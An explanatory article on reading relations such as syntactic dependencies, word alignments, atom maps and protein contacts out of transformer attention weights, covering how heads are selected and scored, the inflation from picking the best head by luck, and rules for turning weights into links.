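# Reading structure out of attention weights in self-supervised models, and when to trust it

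## What attention weights are, and three claims made from them

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the neural network behind most current language models, computes for every pair of tokens in its input. A token is one unit of the input, such as a word or piece of a word in a text, an atom symbol in a written chemical reaction, or an amino acid in a protein. The weight from one token to another lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the network draws on the second token when it updates its description of the first. Researchers have found that these weights often match relations that nobody labelled in the training data, such as which words translate each other or which atom of a starting material becomes which atom of the product. Reading relations off the weights can involve three separate claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

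### Layers, heads and the formula

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates all of them. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, so it produces its own weights. The base version of the text model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of weights for one sentence.

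Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The weight from token i to token j starts as the dot product of i's query and j's key (multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results). Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the calculation for all tokens at once as

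A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The rows of Q are the queries, the rows of K are the keys, and d is the number of entries in each query or key, 64 in the original model. Softmax replaces each entry x with eˣ and divides by the row's total, so the entries in each row are positive and sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the division by √d because they suspected that vectors with many entries give large dot products, which push the softmax into a range where its gradients are very small. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors, oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.

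In the sentence "She ate the apple", the weights out of "apple" form one row of A. Let d be 4, so √d is 2, and the query of "apple" be (1, 2, 0, 1). The keys are invented for the example.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| ate | (2, 1, 3, 2) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| the | (1, 0, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
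| apple | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

The fifth column adds up to about 26.5, and dividing each entry by that total gives the weights. Suppose each value is a single number: 1 for "She", 2 for "ate", 0 for "the" and −1 for "apple". The output is 0.10 × 1 + 0.76 × 2 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.10 × (−1), about 1.5, and nearly all of it comes from "ate". If the value of "ate" were 0, its weight would still be 0.76 but it would contribute nothing, which is the simplest way a token's weight can differ from its contribution.

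Two properties of the table matter for extracting links. Each row sums to 1 (the columns need not), so a head with nothing relevant to match still spreads a total weight of 1 over the row, and some token will get the largest weight. The weights also depend on direction. The weight from "apple" to "ate" and the weight from "ate" to "apple" come from different queries and keys, so one can be large while the other is close to zero.

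### What the training rewards

Self-supervised training uses unlabelled data and makes the model predict parts of the data from the rest. In one of its two main forms, a next-token model predicts each token from the context on its left. In the other, a masked model predicts hidden tokens from the context on both sides (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the positions in each sequence at random. They replaced the token with a special mask token at 80% of these positions and with a random token at 10%, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The model had to predict the original token at each chosen position, and its predictions at other positions did not count towards the loss.

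There is reason to expect attention weights to reflect relations between tokens, even though that objective doesn't refer to them. Suppose a chemical reaction is written as a line of text, reactants first and product after, with one atom in the product hidden. Every atom in the product comes from the reactants, so the hidden atom also appears among them. A head with a large weight from the hidden position to that earlier appearance can copy over the atom's identity, such as sulphur. This improves the prediction, so training strengthens the matrices that produced the weight. The same applies to a hidden French word when its English original is in the same input.

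This argument shows that such heads could help the model, but not that they must arise. If the reactants contain a single sulphur, pointing at it is the obvious strategy. But if they contain twenty carbons, any of them supplies the right letter, so the model needs some other reason to favour the true counterpart, presumably the atom's surroundings. The model might also fill the gap from local patterns in the notation and ignore the reactants altogether. In addition, training rewards predictions at chosen positions, whereas people usually extract links from complete inputs with nothing hidden. This assumes that a head does the same job in both situations, though scoring the links will show whether the assumption is badly wrong.

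In a next-token model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because later tokens would reveal the answer the model has to predict. The scores for later positions are set to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. In the example above, "apple" can still have a large weight on "ate", but "ate" can have none on "apple", so a link between two tokens can appear only in the row of the later one. The model also predicts each word at the position before it, so the weights that helped to choose a word may be in the previous word's row.

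Long prompts also dilute the weights, because each row sums to 1 over everything that came before. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026), a paper on simultaneous speech translation with a next-token model, reports a diagnostic on 78 text samples. On average, drafted pieces of translation had 17% of their weight on the source text and 81% on other parts of the prompt.

### From translation to BERT

Reading attention as a relation predates the transformer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave a recurrent translation network, which processes a sentence word by word, weights over the source words for each word it produced. They interpreted each weight as the probability that the produced word translates that source word. When the network translated "European Economic Area" into French, the weights linked "zone" to "Area", skipping two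 words, and then linked the next French words to the skipped words in reverse order. They also noted that a strict one-to-one alignment fails for the French article in "l'homme", which depends on both "the" and "man", while soft weights can cover both. Their evidence for interpreting the weights as alignments was that they looked right in four plotted sentences.

Three years later, *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared such weights with the output of a statistical word aligner and warned that attention does not play the role that word alignment played in statistical translation. In the same year, Vaswani and colleagues remarked, again based on plotted examples, that many heads of their translation model seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences.

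These were translation models, trained on pairs of sentences. In 2019 several groups turned to BERT, which was trained only on running text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of the 144 heads as a ready-made classifier that links a word to whichever other word gets the largest weight, and scored the links against grammatical annotation. In the same year, Jain and Wallace showed that very different weights could give the same prediction, and Michel and colleagues found that most of BERT's heads could be removed with little loss (both reviewed in Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). These two findings don't contradict the work on grammar, because they test different claims.

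### Three claims and the test each one needs

The recovery claim is that the extracted links match a reference annotation. For example, Clark and colleagues found that for one of BERT's heads, the largest weight out of a direct object falls on its verb in 86.8% of cases. Testing the claim means using a measure of agreement to score the links against an annotation made by people, rules or measurement. This doesn't require knowing how the model works inside.

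The learning claim is that the match comes from what the model learned. This has to be tested against baselines, and the choice of baseline affects how impressive the result looks. Verbs tend to come shortly before their objects, so a rule that ignores the model might also do well. Always picking the word two places to the left scores 40.0% on the same relation, less than half the head's score. Clark and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the weights of all heads, together with word vectors, to find the word that governs each word in a sentence. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 30% when the weights came from a BERT whose layers had random, untrained values. But a classifier given only the word vectors and the distance between words reached 58%, so the advantage that can fairly be credited to BERT's attention is closer to 19 points than 47.

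The use claim is that the model's predictions depend on the relation the weights show. For the head above, it would mean that blocking the weight from objects to verbs makes BERT worse at filling in hidden words. Only an intervention can test this, by changing the weights or switching off the head and checking whether the predictions change. Clark and colleagues did not make this claim. They wrote that a head which has learned a syntactic relation is an important finding even if the model does not always use it.

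A use claim clearly holds in the toy task studied by *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), where models relied on only one of three facts that could be decoded from them. The models were trained on sequences of nested brackets, and the three facts were how deep the current position is, how far apart positions are in the nesting tree, and which open bracket is due to close next. Removing the directions in the token vectors that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention from the current position to the bracket due to close next made performance collapse.

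Interventions also have limits. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, switching off either one changes little, so both look useless. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image transformers that count objects, adds that an intervention can show that a token influences the prediction without showing whether the token carries the relevant information or only passes on an intermediate signal. A use claim about a relation therefore needs both a score, to show that the weights follow the relation, and an intervention, to show that the weights matter.

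Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others, as a study of gene activity shows. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on the activity profiles of some 30 million cells. Its weights recovered known pairs of regulating and regulated genes with an AUROC of 0.66. (AUROC is the probability that a true pair gets a higher score than a false one; guessing gives 0.5.) After Kendiukhov removed what each gene's general activity statistics could explain, the AUROC fell to 0.54. The weights did recover known regulatory pairs, modestly, but those statistics explained most of the match.

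Kendiukhov tested the use claim by switching off the 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads that agreed best with the database of known pairs. The score for predicting which genes respond when another gene is silenced fell from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant loss, while switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. This counts against a use claim about that task. But switching off the "regulatory" heads disturbed the model's own outputs 23 times as much as switching off an equal number of random heads. The heads therefore do matter for something, so a use claim has to name the prediction it is about.

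### A good tool whose use claim is false

For many purposes, it is enough that attention weights recover the structure. *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions* (Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) builds an atom-mapping tool on one head of a masked model, and the tool's maps match the reference in 96.8% of 49,000 test reactions. A chemist who needs atom maps can rely on that score, because the maps would be just as accurate even if the model predicted hidden atoms equally well with the head switched off. Similarly, *AlignAtt4LLM* scores every head of a language model on example sentences with known word alignments and keeps the best eight for each language pair. During live translation, the system uses these heads to check which source words a drafted piece of text draws on. It only needs the heads to keep pointing at the right words.

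When the learning claim fails, the tool may still work, but there is less reason to run the model. In Kendiukhov's data, a gene's variance alone, which is a one-line calculation, predicted the response to silencing with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with about 0.70 for the attention weights.

The use claim matters when someone wants to predict, explain or change what a model does. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description, and often follows the name when the two conflict. After their fine-tuning, it did so in 66.9% of a sample of conflicts. Blocking attention to the option names in four of the 28 layers reduced this to 16.2%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90%. The size of the weights was a fair guide to which layers mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between weight and effect. Across individual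 heads the correlation was only 0.01, so choosing which heads to edit by the size of their weights would have worked no better in this model than choosing at random. The data are synthetic and cover one architecture, but *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for translation. Across 50 linguistic phenomena, a higher average weight on a relation did not necessarily go with better performance.

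## Finding the heads that carry a relation

Most of a model's heads are irrelevant to any given relation. If one of BERT-base's 144 heads links objects to their verbs, its position in the network doesn't reveal this. Researchers find it by testing every head on examples whose links they already know. The search is simple, but it requires labels, and a careless search finds a head that seems to follow the relation even when none does.

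### The search

1. Collect examples with a reference annotation and split them into a selection set and a test set.
2. Run the selection set through the model with nothing hidden and save the weights of every head.
3. Score every head against the annotation in both directions, for example from object to verb and from verb to object. With 144 heads this gives 288 candidates for each relation.
4. Rank the candidates, compare the best with a rule that ignores the model, and choose one or several.
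5. Freeze the choice by writing down the layer, the head and the direction.
6. Score the frozen choice on the test set, once.

Step 4 can also use a threshold. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads of the next-token model GPT-2 that Ryu and Lewis had selected in 2021. These were the heads whose largest weight went from a verb to its subject at least 10% more often than expected from the subject's most common position.

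### Two scores for a head

Top-1 accuracy is the share of annotated pairs for which the head's largest weight falls on the right token. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write it for a set E of annotated pairs (i, j) as

top-1 accuracy = |{(i, j) ∈ E : j = argmax A[i]}| / |E|

where A[i] is row i of the head's weights. The other common score, attention share, asks how much of a head's total weight falls on annotated pairs. With rᵢⱼ equal to 1 for an annotated pair and 0 otherwise, and with sums over all tokens of all sentences, it is

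attention share = Σ Aᵢⱼrᵢⱼ / Σ Aᵢⱼ

Top-1 accuracy and attention share can rank heads differently. Suppose one head gives the right token a weight of 0.3 and fourteen others 0.05 each. This counts as a hit for top-1 accuracy because the right token has the largest weight. A second head gives the right token 0.45 and a single wrong token 0.55, so it has a higher attention share but counts as a miss. Top-1 accuracy is the natural choice if the readout will keep only the largest weight in each row. However, it is computed only over tokens that have the relation, so a head that points every word in the sentence at the verb gets a perfect score for linking objects to their verbs.

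Attention share, the fraction of a head's attention that links grammatically related tokens, covers all tokens, but position can inflate it. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, computed it for GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, using grammatical relations from an automatic parser. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which got 57% of all attention and seemed to serve as a default when no other token was relevant. The head with the highest share, 0.42, attends to the previous token regardless of content. Neighbouring tokens in their corpus are grammatically related 42% of the time, so position alone explains the head's score. Vig and Belinkov detected this by also measuring how much each head's weights vary from sentence to sentence. This head scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its weights barely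 change with the words.

### Grammar in BERT, 2019

The best-known searches looked for dependency relations. A dependency analysis links every word except one to a governing word by a labelled relation. In "She ate the apple", for example, "apple" is linked to "ate" as its direct object. Clark and colleagues tested BERT-base on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a grammatically annotated corpus, and scored every head in both directions. Their baseline was the best fixed offset for each relation, such as two places to the left for direct objects.

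No head did well across all relations. The best one found the governing word 34.5% of the time, against 26.3% for always picking the next word. The best heads for single relations did much better. For all but one of the relations that Clark and colleagues list, the best head pointed from the dependent word to its governor. They suggest this is because a word has exactly one governor but can have several dependents. They also looked for heads that track coreference, the relation between a mention and an earlier mention of the same thing. One head picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a short list of hand-written rules.

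Later that year, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the search on larger models with 384 heads across 24 layers, using a different English corpus and annotation scheme (Universal Dependencies). They kept the fixed-offset baseline and added a second one, the best head for each relation in a BERT-large with random weights. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for six relations that both studies scored.

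| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | Fixed offset | Untrained BERT-large, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" to "apple") | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
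| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The left half of the table comes from Clark and colleagues and the right half from Htut and colleagues, who ignored the direction of a link when scoring, so the halves are only roughly comparable. In both halves, heads beat the offset rule, which only counts positions, by more than 35 points for determiners and direct objects and by less than 10 for adjectives and adverbs. For nouns that modify other nouns, Clark and colleagues' best head got 70.4% and the offset rule 70.2%. The untrained model is a very weak baseline, since the offset rule beats it on every relation in the table.

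The two papers report similar numbers but draw different conclusions. Clark and colleagues conclude that BERT's attention captures a substantial amount of syntax, while Htut and colleagues conclude that looking at the weights directly may not reveal much of it. The conclusions differ mainly because the groups built different things on top of the single heads. Htut and colleagues turned each head's weights into a complete tree for the sentence. No head's trees were much better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour, even though their method started from the correct root word and the chain did not. Clark and colleagues agreed that no single head captures dependency structure as a whole, but their classifier on all heads together found the governing word 61% of the time, even without word vectors. Together, the papers show that a fitted combination of heads holds a good part of a parse,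 though no single head holds a whole one.

Htut and colleagues also found that a stronger model does not necessarily have heads that match syntactic relations more accurately. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer on more text, reached only 69.3% on direct objects and 74.4% on determiners.

### What newer work adds

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes heads that specialise in one grammatical relation as "amply shown" in language and translation models, but the evidence is narrower than that suggests. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, 69% of the papers cover only English, and 81% use purely observational methods. Of the 140 papers that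 look at models' inner workings, 79% report clear positive findings, though publication bias probably raises that figure.

The evidence for somewhat larger next-token models is indirect. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, averaged the weights over all heads and layers and trained a separate parser on the averages. The parser found the governing word 62 to 64% of the time for three models of roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2), and 73 to 81% of the time for three masked models, including BERT. Some of this accuracy comes from the parser's own training, and Clark and colleagues' baseline without attention came close to the lower figures, so the 62 to 64% is not strong evidence about the attention weights.

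Relations are harder to find when the two words are further apart and when the governing words are more diverse, and these two properties predict most of the difference between relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found this in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, which recovered relations from token vectors, not attention weights, in five models from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They conjecture that the effect of diversity comes from attention, because a head has to point in many different directions when the governors have little in common. Adverbial clauses ("because I forgot them") were among the hardest relations to recover in their study, and the best head in Htut and colleagues' BERT-large got only 26.6% on them.

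A search can also find no head for a relation that the model handles well. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that the units most responsive to agreement, as in "she walks" and "they walk", are mainly in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately. Attention units respond more to longer-range relations, such as the one between "herself" and the person it refers to.

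Other recent work ranks heads by their effect on the output. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of translation in multilingual models, replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from another run and measured how the next-word probabilities changed. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single head stood out as controlling the syntax of the translation, while in mGPT the effect was spread over more heads. This method finds heads that affect the output, but it doesn't show that their attention weights match an annotated relation. Conversely, the four subject heads that Timkey and Linzen tested follow subjects well but only partly control the model's predictions.

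### One head, a few heads or all of them

The simplest readout uses only the best head, as the atom-mapping tool of Schwaller and colleagues does. It requires almost no fitting, and anyone can inspect the result. It fails when several heads each carry part of a relation. In BERT-base, Limisiewicz and colleagues found one head that links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away and another that links them at longer distances.

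They therefore took an unweighted average of the attention weights of up to four heads. Their procedure sorts the heads by top-1 accuracy and adds the next one only if the averaged table scores higher than before. Once the set is full, a new head can still replace an old one. For relations within a clause, the average accuracy was 52.8% for the offset rule, 67.8% for one head and 74.1% for up to four. The gain was largest for subjects, at 13 points in the direction from verb to subject. Using more than four heads added little. With a multilingual BERT, the method beat the offset rule in eight of nine languages, but in Korean it scored 32.4% against the rule's 41.8%.

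A regression over all heads goes further and gives each head its own weight. The attention-only classifier of Clark and colleagues has this form. For a word j and a candidate governor i it computes

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ + uₖAᵏⱼᵢ)

where k runs over the 144 heads and w and u are fitted numbers, 288 in total. A sparse regression adds a penalty on the size of these numbers, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so that it selects heads and weights them in one step. The penalty makes it possible to fit hundreds of heads on little data, and for contacts in proteins about twenty labelled structures are enough.

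The number of annotated sentences needed to select heads depends on the relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated their selection with 1, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 sentences. For relations within a clause, 10 sentences were enough to beat the offset rule, and using more than 20 helped only a little. For relations between clauses, which are rarer and span longer distances, accuracy kept rising with more data. When they assembled whole trees from the chosen heads, 43.6% of links were correct with 20 selection sentences and 52.0% with 1,000.

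Those 20 sentences are still labels, so the method is not fully unsupervised. BERT was trained without parse trees, and Clark and colleagues trained nothing to read off a single head, but finding the right head required annotated sentences. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, made this objection to earlier work that extracted phrase structure from attention and chose its heads on hundreds of annotated sentences.

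One study ranked heads without labels, by how well their weights group a sentence into nested phrases. Words in the same phrase should have similar rows of weights. On its own, this rule gives the top rank to a head that gives every word the same row, so the study also rewarded differences between neighbouring phrases. That favoured heads in which each word attends to itself or its neighbour, so the study added a correction for phrase length. On English, across six versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, the label-free selection scored 39.8 on F1, a measure of overlap with the annotated phrases from 0 to 100. The best single head or layer chosen with labels also scored 39.8, and the top 20 heads chosen with labels scored 44.7. A trivial analysis that always branches to the right scores 39.4, so the label-free method is barely better than this baseline in English, though it beats it easily in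 the eight other languages tested. On GPT-2 the method did poorly, scoring 27.2 against 38.5 for the top 20 heads chosen with labels.

Li and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that an ordinary supervised parser, trained on the few annotated sentences that others used for tuning, beat all the unsupervised parsers by a wide margin. If labels are available, the fair comparison for an attention readout is a small supervised model trained on the same labels.

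### The best of 144 heads by luck

Choosing the best head and reporting its score on the same examples inflates the score. The inflation is easy to calculate in the worst case, where no head carries any information about the relation.

Suppose each of 144 heads finds the right token 10% of the time by chance, and there are 50 annotated examples. Each head gets 5 right on average, and the probability that a particular head gets 11 or more right is only 0.94%. But the probability that at least one of 144 independent heads does so is 1 − 0.9906¹⁴⁴, or about 74%. On average, the best head gets 11.3 right, or about 22%. It looks more than twice as good as chance, but on new data it will average 10%. With 384 heads, as in BERT-large, the best head scores about 24% on average by luck.

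The effect shrinks quickly with more examples. With 1,000, the best of 144 useless heads scores about 12.5%. The calculation also assumes that the heads are independent, but Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often behave alike. This leaves fewer independent chances of a high score by luck, so the inflation is somewhat smaller. Trying both directions increases the inflation because it doubles the number of candidates.

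Some of the 2019 results may reflect luck in choosing the best head. Clark and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing heads, and Htut and colleagues report the highest accuracy over all heads on the corpus they scored. This makes no difference for direct objects, because luck can't lift a head from 40% to 87% on a large corpus. But luck could easily account for the 0.2 points by which the best head beats the offset rule on noun modifiers.

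The main problem is rare relations, whose scores can rest on very few examples. Htut and colleagues' scores for clausal subjects ("What he said surprised me") are 22.2, 25.9, 44.4, 48.1, 51.9, 55.6 and 63.0%. All seven are multiples of 1/27, so the corpus probably contains just 27 examples. The untrained model scores higher on clausal subjects than on any other relation, with 22.2%, or 6 out of 27, as one would expect from picking the best of 384 heads on such a small sample. Htut and colleagues also report that BERT improved on clausal subjects, from 48.1 to 63.0%, after further training on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the difference is only four examples.

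The remedy is to select heads on one set of data and score them on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose their English heads on 1,000 automatically annotated sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament and scored them on a separate hand-checked corpus. In the worked example, the lucky head would score about 10%, give or take 4 points, on a second set of 50 examples, which would show that its earlier score was due to chance. When labels are too scarce for two sets, five-fold cross-validation is an alternative. Each round chooses a head on four-fifths of the examples and scores it on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth held out each time. If the five rounds pick five different heads, that is a reason to distrust the selection.

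Everything that someone tunes while looking at the scores should be tuned on the selection data, including the direction, the number of heads, the baseline offset and any changes to the annotation. Limisiewicz and colleagues adapted the reference annotation to BERT's behavior, for example by treating "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject. Without these changes, their verb-to-subject accuracy would have been 70.1% instead of 76.0%. They made the changes after initial experiments and explained them openly. Still, adjusting the reference to the model's output slightly inflates the measured agreement, and the adjustments should be final before anyone looks at the test set.

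## Turning attention weights into links

A chosen head, or an average of several, gives a table of weights. Turning this table into a list of links requires deciding which rows and columns to include, whether a link needs support in both directions, and how many links each token may have. These decisions are as much a part of the readout as the choice of head. The usual order is to drop special tokens, merge word pieces, combine the two directions of attention, correct for tokens that receive high weight from across the input, and then choose the links.

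### Cleaning the table

Models add tokens that no annotation covers, such as the marker between two sentences in BERT's input. These tokens can take much of the attention weight, as the first token did in GPT-2. They should stay in the input, because the model was trained with them, and only their rows and columns should be removed from the finished table. The same applies to brackets, bond signs and ring-closing digits in a written chemical reaction, since they are not atoms.

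After the deletion, the rows no longer sum to 1, and rescaling them can mislead. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.90 on the separator, 0.06 on one word and 0.04 on another. Rescaling turns the last two into 0.60 and 0.40, which looks like a clear preference even though both original weights were tiny. Rescaling doesn't affect a rule that takes the largest weight in each row, but for a threshold or any comparison between rows, the unscaled weights are safer.

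Tokenisers split many words, especially rare ones, into pieces, but annotations link whole words. Clark and colleagues merged the weights before looking for links. They summed the attention to a word's pieces and averaged the attention from them, which keeps each row's total at 1. The alternative is to find links between pieces first, then link two words if any of their pieces are linked. *OmniAlign* (2026), a multilingual word aligner, still uses this rule.

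The two methods can disagree. If a token has weights of 0.30 and 0.25 on the two pieces of one word and 0.35 on an unsplit word, merging first favours the split word, because its weights add up to 0.55. Deciding on pieces first favours the unsplit word. The any-piece rule also gives long words more chances to be linked, so a single word can be linked to several others.

*SimAlign* (Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) compared aligning word pieces with aligning whole words, whose vectors were the averages of their pieces' vectors. On English–German sentences, pieces did slightly better overall (an F1 of 0.81 against 0.79) and clearly better on nouns (0.87 against 0.81), and whole-word matching did badly on rare words. This aligner and the one in *Word Alignment by Fine-tuning Embeddings on Parallel Corpora* (Dou and Neubig, 2021) compare token vectors from a multilingual BERT and don't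 use attention weights. Both produce a score for every pair of words, so their tests of decision rules are useful here, but the rules might rank differently on attention weights.

### Combining the two directions

Two tokens have two weights between them, one in each direction. If the relation is symmetric, as translation and physical contact are, both weights are evidence about the same link. The table below shows an example with tokens a, b and c on one side and x, y and z on the other. Each cell gives the forward weight (from row to column), the backward weight and their sum.

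| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5 |

The forward weights alone link both a and b to x. The sum gives a–x, b–y and c–z, because b's forward weight is only slightly higher on x than on y, and y's weight of 0.6 on b more than makes up the difference.

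Schwaller and colleagues add the attention weights from the two directions to build atom maps. *Mask-Align* (2020), a word aligner, takes the harmonic mean of the two weights, 2pq / (p + q) for weights p and q, assuming that a good link needs a large weight in both directions. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (2020) multiplies the two weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0 have the same sum as weights of 0.4 and 0.4, but their harmonic mean and product are 0. With a sum, a link supported in only one direction can therefore score as high as one supported in both.

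Keeping only links that pass in both directions can help a lot. Dou and Neubig measured the alignment error rate, which runs from 0 to 100 (lower is better), before any fine-tuning. On French–English, the error rate was 14.4 in one direction and 12.2 in the other, but 5.6 for links that passed in both. On German–English, it fell from 24.7 and 22.6 to 17.4.

Some relations should keep their direction. In a dependency analysis, "apple" depends on "ate" and not the reverse, and summing the attention weights in both directions loses that distinction. In next-token models, tokens can't attend to later tokens, so one of the two weights between any pair of tokens is always zero. Multiplying the two weights would remove every link, while summing them leaves the existing weights unchanged.

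### Correcting for tokens that attract weight from everywhere

Some tokens get large weights from almost every other token. The standard remedy comes from the study of proteins, where researchers look for positions that change together in the course of evolution. Such scores contain a background from random noise and from shared ancestry, and Dunn, Wahl and Gloor (2008), in *Mutual information without the influence of phylogeny or entropy*, proposed a way to estimate that background for each pair of positions and remove it. With Fᵢⱼ as the score of the pair, this average product correction is

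corrected Fᵢⱼ = Fᵢⱼ − (Fᵢ. F.ⱼ / F..)

where Fᵢ. is the average of row i, F.ⱼ the average of column j and F.. the average of the whole table. *adabmDCA 2.0* (2025), a software package for analysing protein families, writes the same formula with sums in place of averages. The result is identical because the numbers of rows and columns cancel.

The subtracted term is the score the pair would have if its score depended only on how high i and j score in general. If every score were a product of a row factor and a column factor, Fᵢⱼ = rᵢcⱼ, every corrected score would be 0. The correction therefore removes a token's general tendency to score high or low and keeps what is specific to the pair. Every row and column of the corrected scores averages 0, so about half of the scores may be negative, and a threshold chosen before the correction no longer applies.

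The formula simplifies for a full table of attention weights in one direction. Every row sums to 1, so every row average equals the overall average, and the correction subtracts from each weight the average of its column. In the example, the average forward weight is 0.43 on x and 0.27 on y. Token b's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.07 on x and from 0.4 to 0.13 on y, so b now points to y without using the backward weights.

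The averages should cover only pairs that could be links. *Fast and accurate multivariate Gaussian modeling of protein families* (2014) leaves out the diagonal, where each position is paired with itself. This matters for attention weights because heads in which tokens attend to themselves would otherwise have inflated averages. The correction also doesn't distinguish a token that attracts weight regardless of its links from one that has many partners. A verb with five dependents should get weight from all five, but the correction treats part of that weight as background. It therefore suits relations in which tokens have roughly equal numbers of partners.

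How much the correction helps has to be measured for each model. Thorstenson (2026) tested the 650-million-parameter protein model ESM-2 with and without it in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, a preprint by an independent researcher. For both the best single head and an average of ten heads, the correction changed the share of correct contacts among the top-ranked pairs by at most 0.4 percentage points, and on one of the two test sets it slightly lowered that share. Earlier work on another protein model had treated the correction as essential. Thorstenson suggests that training had already removed most of the background from the late layers of ESM-2, but did not test this explanation.

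### Rules for deciding on links

The table shows the common rules applied to the example. The last column gives the kind of relation each rule suits.

| Rule | Links in the example | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Most-attended token, forward | a–x, b–x, c–z | Each token has exactly one partner, but partners can be shared, as with words and their governors |
| Mutual most-attended (intersection) | a–x, c–z | One-to-one relations where a missing link does less harm than a wrong one |
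| Union of both directions | a–x, b–x, b–y, c–z | Lists of candidates for a person or a later step to check |
| Forward weight above 0.35 | a–x, b–x, b–y, c–z | Tokens with any number of partners, including none, as with contacts in proteins |
| Greedy one-to-one, forward | a–x, b–y, c–z | Every token has its own partner, as with atoms in a product |
| Optimal transport, on the sum | a–x, b–y, c–z | Relations that should spread evenly over both sides |
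| Spanning tree | Does not apply | Complete parses of a sentence |

The usual rule for a single direction links each token to its *most-attended token*. It always returns a link, even when a word has no counterpart. The *intersection* keeps a pair only if each token is the other's top match. In the example, b's top match is x, but x's top match is a, so b and y get no link.

*Thresholds* make the intersection more flexible. Dou and Neubig keep every pair whose score exceeds a threshold in both directions, which allows several links per word. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 gives a–x, b–y and c–z, and lowering it to 0.25 adds b–x. A good threshold depends on the model and the length of the input, so it needs tuning on the selection data. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* avoids a threshold by keeping a fixed number of top-scoring pairs, equal to the length of the shorter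 sentence. Some tokens can then have no link and others can have several.

Growing rules start from the intersection and add neighbouring links from the union. They worked well for older statistical aligners, but in Dou and Neubig's experiments with multilingual BERT they raised the error rate on four of five language pairs, for example from 5.6 to 9.2 on French–English. On the fifth, Romanian–English, it fell from 27.9 to 27.0.

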